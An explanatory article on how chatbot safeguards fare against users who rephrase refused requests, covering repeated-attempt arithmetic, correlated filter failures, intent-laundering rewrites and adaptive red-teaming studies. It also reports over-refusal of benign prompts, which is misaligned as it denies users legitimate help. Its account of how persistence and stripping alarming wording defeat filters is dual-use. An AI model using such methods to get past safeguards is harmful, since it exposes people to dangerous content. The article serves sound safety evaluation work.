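# Human review and automated filters against users who rephrase refused requests

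## What happens when a chatbot refuses, and who asks again?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests written in everyday language. The companies that run them want some requests declined, usually those for weapons instructions or help with fraud. A refusal is a reply in which the model, or a filter around it, declines a request. Refusals are rarely final, because the user can rephrase the request, changing the wording but not the purpose, and can do so many times. To deal with such users, providers have automated filters that look for suspicious conversations and people who read the ones the filters flag. How much these measures add depends on what information each has and on who is asking again, since most people who repeat themselves to a chatbot have done nothing wrong.

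### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison. The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the provider trained the model, before the conversation, on many harmful requests paired with refusals until it produced refusals of its own. This safeguard can use the whole conversation and adds no delay, since the refusal is the answer the model writes, but it can only shape that answer.

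A filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It checks a single message or answer and can block it immediately. An input filter may check the user's message before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the model's answer and can cut it off or withhold it. Both must work quickly and use little compute because the user is waiting.

Refusals at these three points look much the same from outside. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them in tests of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5 was the only one for which the provider's own classifier stopped a substantial share of the prompts.

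The next safeguard is a monitor, a system that reads conversations and flags suspicious ones, and may also block them. It can run during the chat or hours later on stored conversations, when it can be slower and more thorough. A stateful monitor also keeps evidence from earlier messages, sessions or accounts, so it can connect today's request with one the model refused yesterday.

Escalation means passing a case from an automated check to one that uses more computing power, or to a person. In human review, a person reads the flagged conversation and decides what happens to the answer, the account or the case. This takes minutes at best, plus any time in a queue, and by then the user already has the answer unless the system held it back. The last layer is action on the account, such as a warning, restriction or suspension. It comes too late to stop the first answer, but it is the only step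 on this path aimed at the user's future attempts. The user can get around it by opening a new account or switching to a rival chatbot.

### Hits, false alarms and successful attacks

Three measures recur in what follows. The counts below are invented, for a monitor that reads 10,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
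| Harmless conversations | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Harmless conversations are so much more common that, even at this low rate, 198 of the 278 flags, about 71%, fall on people who did nothing wrong.

Attack success rate, which is used to test the safeguards as a whole, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. If 4 of 100 harmful requests succeed on the first attempt and 15 succeed within ten, the rate is 4% at one attempt and 15% at ten. A rate reported without the number of attempts is close to useless.

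Refusals are hard to count accurately. A common shortcut is to search replies for stock phrases of apology. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* compared this method with the judgments of two independent language models. The phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

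### Who asks again

People often ask a chatbot more than once. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project in which participants report how their own chats went, found at least one follow-up prompt in 61.5% of conversations. Participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-ups and 12.0% of those without, so much of the repetition is just people trying to get a usable answer.

Some users who ask again had a harmless request refused by mistake. This is called over-refusal, and it comes partly from the training examples. Harmful requests contain plenty of harmless language ("can you help me", "make a video"), and a model can come to associate that language with refusing too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by stripping the harmful part out of training requests and giving the harmless remainder to small models. One of them, a version of Llama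 3, refused 3.63% of these cleaned requests before refusal training and 71.37% afterwards, even though refusal examples carried only a fifth of the weight in training. When the researchers paraphrased the cleaned requests loosely, dropping some details, the rate fell to 45.38%. These percentages come from models trained for the experiment and can't be assumed to hold for commercial chatbots, but they suggest that it is sensible for an innocent user to reword a refused question.

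Other mistaken refusals have little to do with danger. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 programming conversations from WildChat, a public log of chats with OpenAI's models. It found an explicit refusal in 138 of them, though the sample over-represents refusals. In one case the model called the automated collection of data from websites unethical. The real obstacle was that it had no internet access, so a programmer who argued with that reply would be correcting an error.

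Other users are curious and want to find out what the chatbot will refuse. They are probably over-represented in the public logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, describes the users of WildChat and a second log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, as leaning towards enthusiasts and testers.

People in distress are a very different case. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the respondents. Thirteen of the 32 users had met refusals. One man had remarked that alcohol tires him more than it did when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Some interviewees later came to accept the refusal. One went to a different company's chatbot, so neither company had the whole sequence in its records. The clinicians mostly favoured referring people to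 human care, but warned that someone who already feels hopeless may take a refusal as another rejection. The sample is too small and self-selected to establish how common any of this is.

The remaining group is people who intend to cause harm, and the safeguards exist because of them. They have the strongest reason to try again, and they can prepare in advance. They are also the hardest to count, since a chat log does not record what a user plans to do with the answer.

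### Why their second messages look alike

After a refusal, all four groups tend to restate the request, explain it, and perhaps complain. The text of the request may not help tell them apart. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used neutral requests that fit an innocent motive and a malicious one equally well. A request for classic jokes, for example, can come from the editor of a humour book or from someone looking for material to turn against a group of people. In the study, 480 participants acted out the motives and rated the replies, giving 3,840 ratings in all. Motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Participants liked full answers and disliked flat refusals, and replies with general information but no usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Because the participants were only acting, this is weak evidence about real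 offenders, but it gives no reason to expect that an irritated second message is a sign of malicious intent.

Added explanation is no better as a sign of intent. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) broke 211,414 opening requests from 18,964 WildChat users into parts, such as the task itself and the background supplied with it. Long-term users typically made a bare request in their first conversation, and by the twentieth more of them added context. So a user who comes back with a fuller account of who they are and why they need something is doing what practised users generally do. A liar supplies the same kind of account, and the chatbot cannot check it.

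Clinicians in the study by Tang and colleagues pointed out that a professional would ask what the person is really after, and several users wanted chatbots to do the same before refusing. Asking would probably prevent many innocent requests from being refused, but it would also give dishonest users a chance to invent a cover story. Users in the study recognised this tension.

### What the logs show

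The largest study of behaviour after a refusal is Kireyev's, with 354,127 English-language conversations involving 15 models released between 2023 and mid-2025. It uses the fact that chatbot replies contain an element of chance: the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two situations, adjusting for the content of the prompt and for a risk score from OpenAI's moderation software. The target quantity is

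E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

where T = 1 marks a conversation whose first reply was a refusal, and Y is 1 if the user then wrote again and 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome with the refusal and Y(0) the outcome had the model answered instead.

Users of one model, Koala-13b, wrote again 21 percentage points less often after a refusal, but adjusting for the content of their prompts reduced the gap to about 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by roughly 3 to 17 points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and user pool with enough data, and had no clear effect in the other six.

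Most users stop after a refusal. The 13 pools contain 22,242 conversations that opened with a refusal, and the user sent another message in only 3,046 of them, about 14%. A language model sorted those messages, and of the ones that contained any text, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request. Another 20% tried to manipulate or pressure the chatbot, compared with 6.5% of the messages that followed an answer. So at most about 11% of the refused conversations continued with a written repeat or an attempt at manipulation or pressure in the very next message.

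Persistence also seems to be concentrated in certain users. In one pool of conversations, in which an older GPT-3.5 model received risky prompts, people appeared 8.2 points more likely to write again after a refusal, though the uncertainty interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate shrank to 1.9 points, because the rest of the increase came from the same persistent people appearing repeatedly.

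All these figures cover only single conversations, which is a serious limit. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and linked each prompt to the earlier one it most resembled, even across separate chats. In 94.2% of the linked cases, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation. Story writers are unusual in that they tend to start a new chat for every version, so the figure for other requests could be much lower. But Kireyev's 14% still leaves out anyone who reacts to a refusal by opening a new chat.

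The same study counted exact repeats. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. The repeats after an answer mean that many people resend a prompt merely to get another version. Long series of revisions can also occur without a struggle with the safeguards. The models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others, and explicit series ran longer. But when Deshmukh and colleagues compared only series without a single refusal, explicit series were still 1.54 times as large, because these users kept going out of interest in the subject.

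Most people who used jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model drop its refusals, started with one instead of turning to it after a refusal. In 83.1% of the series that contained a jailbreak prompt, the first one opened the series. A count of reactions to refusals misses the people who start this way.

Smaller studies also show some users leaving after a refusal and others rewording the request. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), some undergraduates rewrote a refused request, and one of them got a usable outline after two wasted turns. Another student responded to the refusal with an insult and left.

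None of this gives a good estimate of how often people reword a refused request. Kireyev's 58% combines exact repeats with new wordings and covers only one conversation at a time, the 17% from the story prompts covers only exact repeats, and neither log shows whether a user went to a rival chatbot. The logs may also be unrepresentative in opposite ways. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, point out that people who have agreed to be recorded may behave better than they do in private. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that WildChat attracted some users because it let them try forbidden prompts anonymously. No one knows which effect is larger.

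### How many repeat requests are innocent

Who asks again after a refusal depends heavily on over-refusal, since users may innocently repeat any harmless request that a model turns down. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote 340 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights, and graded the replies by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of these prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4% and DeepSeek-Coder 21.1%. (The paper gives conflicting figures for a fourth model, Qwen2-VL, with 57.2% in the text and 27.4% in the table, so that result is best ignored.) The two models with the fewest mistaken refusals also let more harmful prompts through. Of 240 harmful prompts, DeepSeek-R1 refused 81.3% and Llama-3.3 refused 83.75%.

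Results were worse for prompts whose harmlessness depended on the setting. The researchers also wrote 600 prompts across 30 scenarios, such as a game or an ethics course. Each prompt was harmless inside its scenario but often not outside it. DeepSeek-R1 did best, fully answering a little over 60% of them. This is a problem for users who return with an honest explanation, because the model has to take that explanation into account.

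These models are now old, but their successors still refuse benign prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* recorded at least 354 such refusals for each of its six models from 2025 and 2026, and 1,403 for one of them. These counts come from a test collection, so they don't show how often the models refuse benign prompts in everyday use.

If DeepSeek-R1's two rates held for the 10,000 conversations in the table, 100 of them harmful, the model would refuse roughly 386 harmless requests and 81 harmful ones. If both groups asked again equally often, about 83% of the repeat requests would be harmless. If the harmful users were three times as persistent, the harmless share would fall to about 61%. Everyday requests are less tricky than prompts built to look dangerous, so the model may refuse fewer of the harmless ones. If it refused only 1% of them, or 99 requests, the harmless share of repeat requests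 would be 55% with equal persistence and 29% if the harmful users asked again three times as often. How suspicious a repeated request is therefore depends on the everyday rate of over-refusal and the difference in persistence, and the public logs measure neither.

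## Why does a filter that judges each message alone fail against repeated attempts?

A filter that checks one message at a time keeps no record of earlier ones. When a user sends the fortieth version of a refused request, the filter scores it as if it were the first and applies the same threshold. Because the user needs only one version to get through, even a filter with a low error rate will usually fail against someone who keeps trying. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many attempts that takes.

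### The odds over many attempts

Suppose that a harmful request has a probability p of getting past the safeguards each time the user sends it, and that the attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the safeguards stop 98% of attempts, the user has an 18% chance of success within 10 attempts, 51% within 35 and 87% within 100.

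A provider could try to make p, the chance that the filter misses a single attempt, so small that persistence is no longer worthwhile. Holding the chance of success within 100 attempts to 5% requires a p of about 0.05%, or one miss in 1,950 attempts. Holding it to 5% within 1,000 attempts requires roughly one miss in 19,500. But halving p only doubles the number of attempts a user needs, which is little extra work for someone who sends them with a program.

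A stricter threshold also blocks more harmless messages, and those errors accumulate in the same way. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of harmless messages and its mistakes were independent, about half of users who sent 35 harmless messages would have at least one blocked.

### When some requests never get through

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that half of all harmful requests get through 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2%, but within 100 attempts, 98% of the first half get through at least once and none of the second half do. The overall success rate is then 49% instead of the 87% the formula gives, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

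A short test would barely show the difference. Within ten attempts, the success rate is 18.3% if all requests are equally vulnerable and 16.8% if only half are vulnerable, and a tester would need more than 2,000 requests to tell those figures apart with any confidence. Two systems can therefore have the same success rate at one attempt and nearly the same rate at ten, but differ by almost 40 percentage points at 100.

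Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in records of repeated attacks on several commercial and open models. The attacks used 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For any single prompt, the chance of success rose as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts rose far more slowly, because some prompts were so unlikely to succeed that they kept the average low for thousands of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the attempts allowed, and its average rose faster than the other models' averages.

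Extrapolating from a few attempts can therefore overstate or understate later success. Putting the average single-attempt rate into the formula overstates it, as in the example above. Using each request's own observed rate tends to understate it, because a request that fails in all 100 test attempts gets an estimated success rate of zero. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

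Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the size of this second error. They ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 159 requests and two different judges of success. From 100 attempts per request they tried to predict the attack success rate at 1,000, which turned out to lie between 72% and 100%. The calculation from observed rates missed by 12 points on average and never erred on the high side. Their own method first estimates how success chances vary across requests, and it missed by 1.7 points. For large numbers of attempts it comes down to

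S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where S(n) is the success rate measured at n attempts and N is the larger number of attempts to predict. The exponent α comes from the data and is smaller when more of the requests are close to impossible. If α is 0.4, a value the researchers used in a simulation, then going from 100 attempts to 1,000 breaks about 60% of the requests that had held out so far.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Anyone who compared the two on a single attempt would have misjudged which was the greater threat from a user who keeps trying.

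Success rates for attacks on recent commercial models also fall below the simple formula. They are for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, so they are not direct evidence about refused questions. But they are among the few published rates for one system at several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives those for the two newest models. The formula column is calculated from the first-attempt rate.

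| Model | Success at first attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula is close for small numbers of attempts and badly off for large ones, much as we would expect if difficulty is unequal. Even so, repeated attempts succeeded far more often than single ones. Opus 4.5 stopped more than 95% of single attempts but failed in 63% of cases within 100 attempts. Opus 5 is far stronger, but its failure rate also rose tenfold between the first attempt and the fifteenth.

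### Why a new wording can change the verdict

So far we have treated the outcome of each attempt as random. In practice, an attempt that succeeds must differ somehow from one that fails, and when users rephrase a request, the difference is probably the wording.

A filter learns from labelled examples to turn text into a score. The purpose of a request is not written in the text, so the filter has to infer it from words that usually go with harm. Two messages with the same purpose can therefore score on opposite sides of the threshold. The model's own trained refusals have the same weakness, as the experiment with cleaned-up training requests showed.

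In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied this instability using 2,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. They wrote five rewordings of each and used automated checks to confirm that the meaning stayed close, the text changed and the result remained harmless. They sent the prompts to nine models. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of them and Qwen 2.5 7B only 1.9%.

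The researchers also compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the two prompts in each pair, and classed refusals with a high score as severe contradictions. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

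This score is an indirect measure and does not give the share of users who would get contradictory answers. The study also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount them badly. The study is decent evidence that models are inconsistent in which harmless prompts they refuse, but it provides no evidence about harmful prompts.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on 370 harmful requests from public test sets. They prepared four rewordings of each request in advance, so that every model received identical text. Software that cannot refuse produced three of the rewordings, and a language model produced the fourth. A version of Claude judged whether each answer gave usable harmful content, and its verdicts agreed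 well with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 answers.

No single kind of rewording reliably raised compliance. Of the 20 combinations of model and rewording, only six gave results that differed from those for the original wording by more than chance would explain, and five of those six produced fewer unsafe answers. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini, where the answers to 24 requests went from safe to unsafe and the answers to two went from unsafe to safe. The tests could detect only fairly lopsided effects, so they may have missed some smaller ones.

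Yet the models were clearly more vulnerable than the original wordings suggested, because different requests failed under different wordings.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original wording | Highest rate for any one wording | Unsafe under at least one of five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
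| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

A user who tried all five wordings of each request on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have succeeded with 27.8% of the requests, even though each of the four rewordings produced fewer unsafe answers than the original did. A developer who checked the rewordings one by one would wrongly conclude that rewording makes this model safer. In the test, 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Across the five models, this share ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

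Chance variation in the replies does not explain this. When the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, at the setting that minimises randomness, no request changed from safe to unsafe. Rewordings that accidentally changed the meaning do not explain it either. Counting only the rewordings that the judge considered faithful lowered the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 27.8% to 25.9%.

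The results for the five wordings were far from independent, though. If they had been independent, the separate rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro would combine to about 42%. The observed rate is lower, at 27.8%, because the model fails repeatedly on many of the same requests and doesn't fail on others in any version, so the requests differ in difficulty here too.

Harmless prompts were just as unstable. Between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one other. This makes the problem hard to fix by moving the threshold, because the same uneven boundary lets through some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones.

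The study has limits that affect how its numbers should be interpreted. Three of the rewordings came from related software and probably resemble one another more than a person's own attempts would. The models are now old, and because the wordings were fixed in advance, nobody in the experiment used one refusal to improve the next attempt.

### What a user learns from a refusal

A user can learn from each refusal. It shows that one wording failed, which narrows the search for one that works, and it may also reveal why if the reply names the rule or objects to a particular detail.

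Attempts are not independent if the user learns from each refusal, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success starts at 2% and grows by a tenth with each refusal, so that the second attempt has a 2.2% chance and the third 2.42%. Within ten attempts the user succeeds 28% of the time, compared with 18% if the chance stayed at 2%. The growth rate is invented, but even a little learning makes a difference.

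Repeated failure is also evidence that a request can never succeed. In the example where half the requests can never succeed, a request that has failed 50 times has only about a 12% chance of being one that can. The next attempt then has about a 0.5% chance of success, down from 2% at the start. Whether persistence becomes more or less rewarding over time depends on which of these effects is stronger. The filter doesn't change that balance, because it judges the fifty-first attempt without considering the previous fifty.

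In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained one language model to attack another that did not change. The attacker's only reward signal was whether an attack had worked. Its success rate began low and climbed throughout training, so pass or fail was enough to learn from, at least for a program with a very large number of attempts. People get far fewer attempts, but they can read the reply and think about it.

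### Human testers against a trained model

The same study had people attack the model, so the formula can be compared with human persistence. The study concerns the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should follow the operating company's instructions over a user's when they conflict. In a typical task, the company's instructions forbid the model to reveal a four-digit code or use a certain word, and the tester tries to make it do so. No task involves weapons instructions or other refused content. The tasks measure how well a rule holds against a determined user, so an attempt succeeds if the model breaks the rule, whether or not its answer contains working instructions for anything.

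OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to doctorates, and told them to refine their attacks based on the replies. For most combinations of model and task type, successful testers split a $510 bounty, which rewarded work on the hard tasks and discouraged people from sharing what they had found.

The attacks targeted three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version of it with extra training on such conflicts, and that trained version with an output monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that read the conversation and judged whether the answer had broken the rules. If it flagged the answer, the attempt counted as a failure.

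| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success | Published rate per attempt | Formula, using that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 0.015 | 39% |
| With extra training | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.004 | 19% |
| With extra training and monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.002 | 8% |

The formula's estimate is close for two of the systems and too high for the model with extra training alone. This comparison is weak evidence because the paper doesn't define its rate per attempt. Dividing the success rate by the average number of attempts gives 0.011, 0.002 and 0.002, which matches the published figure only for the system with the monitor. The published rate may be an average of each tester's own ratio, which would give more weight to quick successes, but that is a guess.

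A sounder approach is to ignore the published rate and calculate what constant chance of success per attempt would produce the observed results. That chance is about 1.4% for the original model, 0.24% after training and 0.17% with the monitor added. By this rough measure, training the model cut the chance almost sixfold without an added filter, even though people tried harder on average against the trained model.

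The monitor's contribution is less certain. Success fell from 11.7% to 7.1%, or from about 31 tasks to 19, a difference small enough that chance could explain some of it. Testers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system, 43 instead of 52. With 43 attempts, the trained model without a monitor would have had an expected success rate of about 9.7%, so roughly two points of the 4.6-point drop may be due to fewer attempts.

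Even the best of the three systems failed on one task in 14 after about 43 attempts. The rate could be higher or lower for refused content, since the tasks are so different.

### Would more filters solve the problem?

A natural response is to put several filters in a row. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, a harmful message should get past both only 1% of the time. A third filter with the same miss rate would reduce that to 0.1%.

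This multiplication works only if the filters fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two filters that see the same message. If they miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When ρ is zero, the combined miss rate is the product of the two filters' miss rates. For two filters that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 5.5%. Over 35 attempts with equally difficult requests, the user's chance of success would be 86% instead of 30%. A second filter would still help, but much less than if the two filters' misses were uncorrelated.

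Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the multiplication on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. These included simple checks on the text, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model (a language model trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or harmful). An automated attack took account of the safeguard in place as it searched for ways to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

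Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and one other safeguard reduced it to 65%. The remaining five made no measurable difference. With all seven working together, the attack succeeded on 2.3% of requests, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the guard model alone.

To test layering without the dominant component, the researchers removed the guard model and attacked the other six components together. They predicted that 47% of requests would get through, the share that had got past all six in separate tests. (Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given about 14%, but that unfairly counts the model's own refusals six times.) In the combined test, 57% got through. This was better than the 65% let through by the best single component, but less than half the predicted improvement.

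The filters missed many of the same requests, mostly because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever stood in the way. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model. No pair of safeguards agreed measurably more than two separate runs of the attack did with no safeguard present. The unequal difficulty of requests slows down a persistent user, but it also means the filters' error rates can't simply be multiplied, because requests that get past one filter are more likely than others to get past the next.

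The guard model looked much weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with a second automated attack, in which a language model read each reply before writing its next prompt. This attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the original. As one would expect from so few tries, it did far worse than the original against most of the safeguards, but it succeeded on 19% of requests against the guard model, compared with 3% for the original. Both attacks used feedback and they differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reading the replies. But a provider that had tested only with the slower original attack would have underestimated the second attack's success rate against the guard model by a factor of about six.

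The full stack refused far more harmless prompts than any single safeguard did. In a set of 100 harmless prompts, the unprotected model refused 8. At least one safeguard refused 60 when each was tested alone, so the forecast for the full stack was 60 refusals. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. It also refused 398 of 400 other harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them.

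These results come from old and weakly trained models, and some of the safeguards were so poorly suited to the attacks that they hardly ever fired. On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, the six-layer stack without the guard model let through 6.3% of requests, while the separate tests had predicted 1.3%. But Llama 2 refused so many harmless prompts by itself that the study could not measure how layering affected innocent users. A commercial provider's filters may complement one another better. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, added safeguards lowered the rate of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Still, the study undermines the practice of calculating a stack's strength from separate tests of its parts, since the estimate was too favourable in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

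Adding more filters of the same kind doesn't remove the user's advantage of being able to keep trying. The added filters lower each attempt's chance of success, sometimes by a lot, but they still score each message as if it were the first and don't use the evidence from a long run of refused attempts.

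## How do test suites that ask only once overstate safety?

Many published safety scores for chatbots come from static tests, in which the tester sends a fixed list of prompts regardless of how the system answers. The tester usually sends each prompt once. A judge, which may be a person, a phrase search or another language model, then decides which answers are harmful. If the judge marks 8 of 200 answers as harmful, the attack success rate is 4%, and the developer can report that the model withstood 96% of harmful requests.

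If we read that 96% as a measure of safety, we assume that refused users leave. Most do, as Kireyev's chat logs showed, but a static test ends at the first refusal, so it leaves out the people who try again. In an adaptive test, the tester continues after a refusal and changes the next prompt based on the last answer.

Asking only once is just one reason static test scores can overstate safety. The prompts often contain words that make them easy to recognise as harmful, and many are older than the defence they are supposed to test. The judge may also confuse refusals, garbled answers and real help, which can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is.

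### Sending each request once

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much a single attempt can miss. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and sent each one once to Llama 2 7B. None got a harmful answer by any of their three judging methods. They then sent each request 100 times with the wording unchanged. By the judging method that counted the fewest successes, 25 of the 50 got at least one harmful answer. An informal reading by hand found about 21.

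The researchers left the randomness of the replies at the software's default setting. This probably explains why their result differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, who repeated unchanged requests with minimal randomness and saw no such shift.

A model can easily pass a test that sends each request once and fail one that repeats each request many times. Suppose every request has a 0.7% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. By the formula for repeated attempts, about half of the requests succeed within 100 attempts, but a test that sends 50 such requests once has a 70% chance of finding no failures. Real requests differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. Llama 2 7B is also a small model from 2023, and current models may fail far less often per attempt, but a perfect score on 50 single attempts is poor evidence of that.

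### Requests that give themselves away

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests rely heavily on words with obviously bad connotations, and some even mention wanting to avoid getting caught. They are also repetitive. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another, and only 207 of the 520 remained after the researchers removed close duplicates. A model that has learned to refuse one such request therefore has its score raised several times for refusing near-copies of it.

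To find out how much the wording mattered, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to remove the alarming language but keep its purpose and details. They sent the rewritten requests to ten models and counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and usable in practice. The third test set, StrongREJECT, is another public list, which they did not use to design the method.

| Test set | Average success, original wording | Average success, rewritten once |
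|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Each model received each rewritten request only once, so these figures don't reflect the effect of persistence. With up to five rewritings per request, and the failed versions used as feedback, every model gave harmful answers to at least 90% of the requests.

Ordinary paraphrasing has a much smaller effect. Three of the ten models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also tested by Zhou and colleagues. In that study, no single wording got harmful answers to more than 15.1% of requests. Golchin and Wetter's rewriting succeeded against the same three models 79.5% to 89% of the time on HarmBench. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences probably don't explain most of such a large gap.

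The experiment doesn't prove that the alarming words alone kept the scores down, because the rewriting changed more than vocabulary. Another weakness is that GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers. On a sample of 100 answers, though, its judgments matched the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time on harmfulness and 94% on practicality, so judging errors can't explain a rise from 4% to 88%. The paper's claim that real offenders rarely use such blatant language is weaker. It is plausible, but it is an assumption, and some offenders presumably do write that way.

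### Attacks older than the defence

Developers may train a filter on published attack prompts, or adjust it until it blocks them. If they then test it on similar prompts, a good score shows that the filter recognises known attacks, but not that it will stop a user who tries a new one.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team chose an attack to suit each defence, gave it a large computing budget and checked the successes by hand. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

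Many of these defences guard against prompt injection, but some are meant to stop users who want harmful answers. One of those failed on 98% of HarmBench requests and another failed on 100%. Of four separate filters that the team tested against prompt injection, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

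In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes each to get harmful answers in conversation. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences that automated single-message attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues urged caution in comparing the two rates because the human testers had freedoms that the automated attacks lacked.

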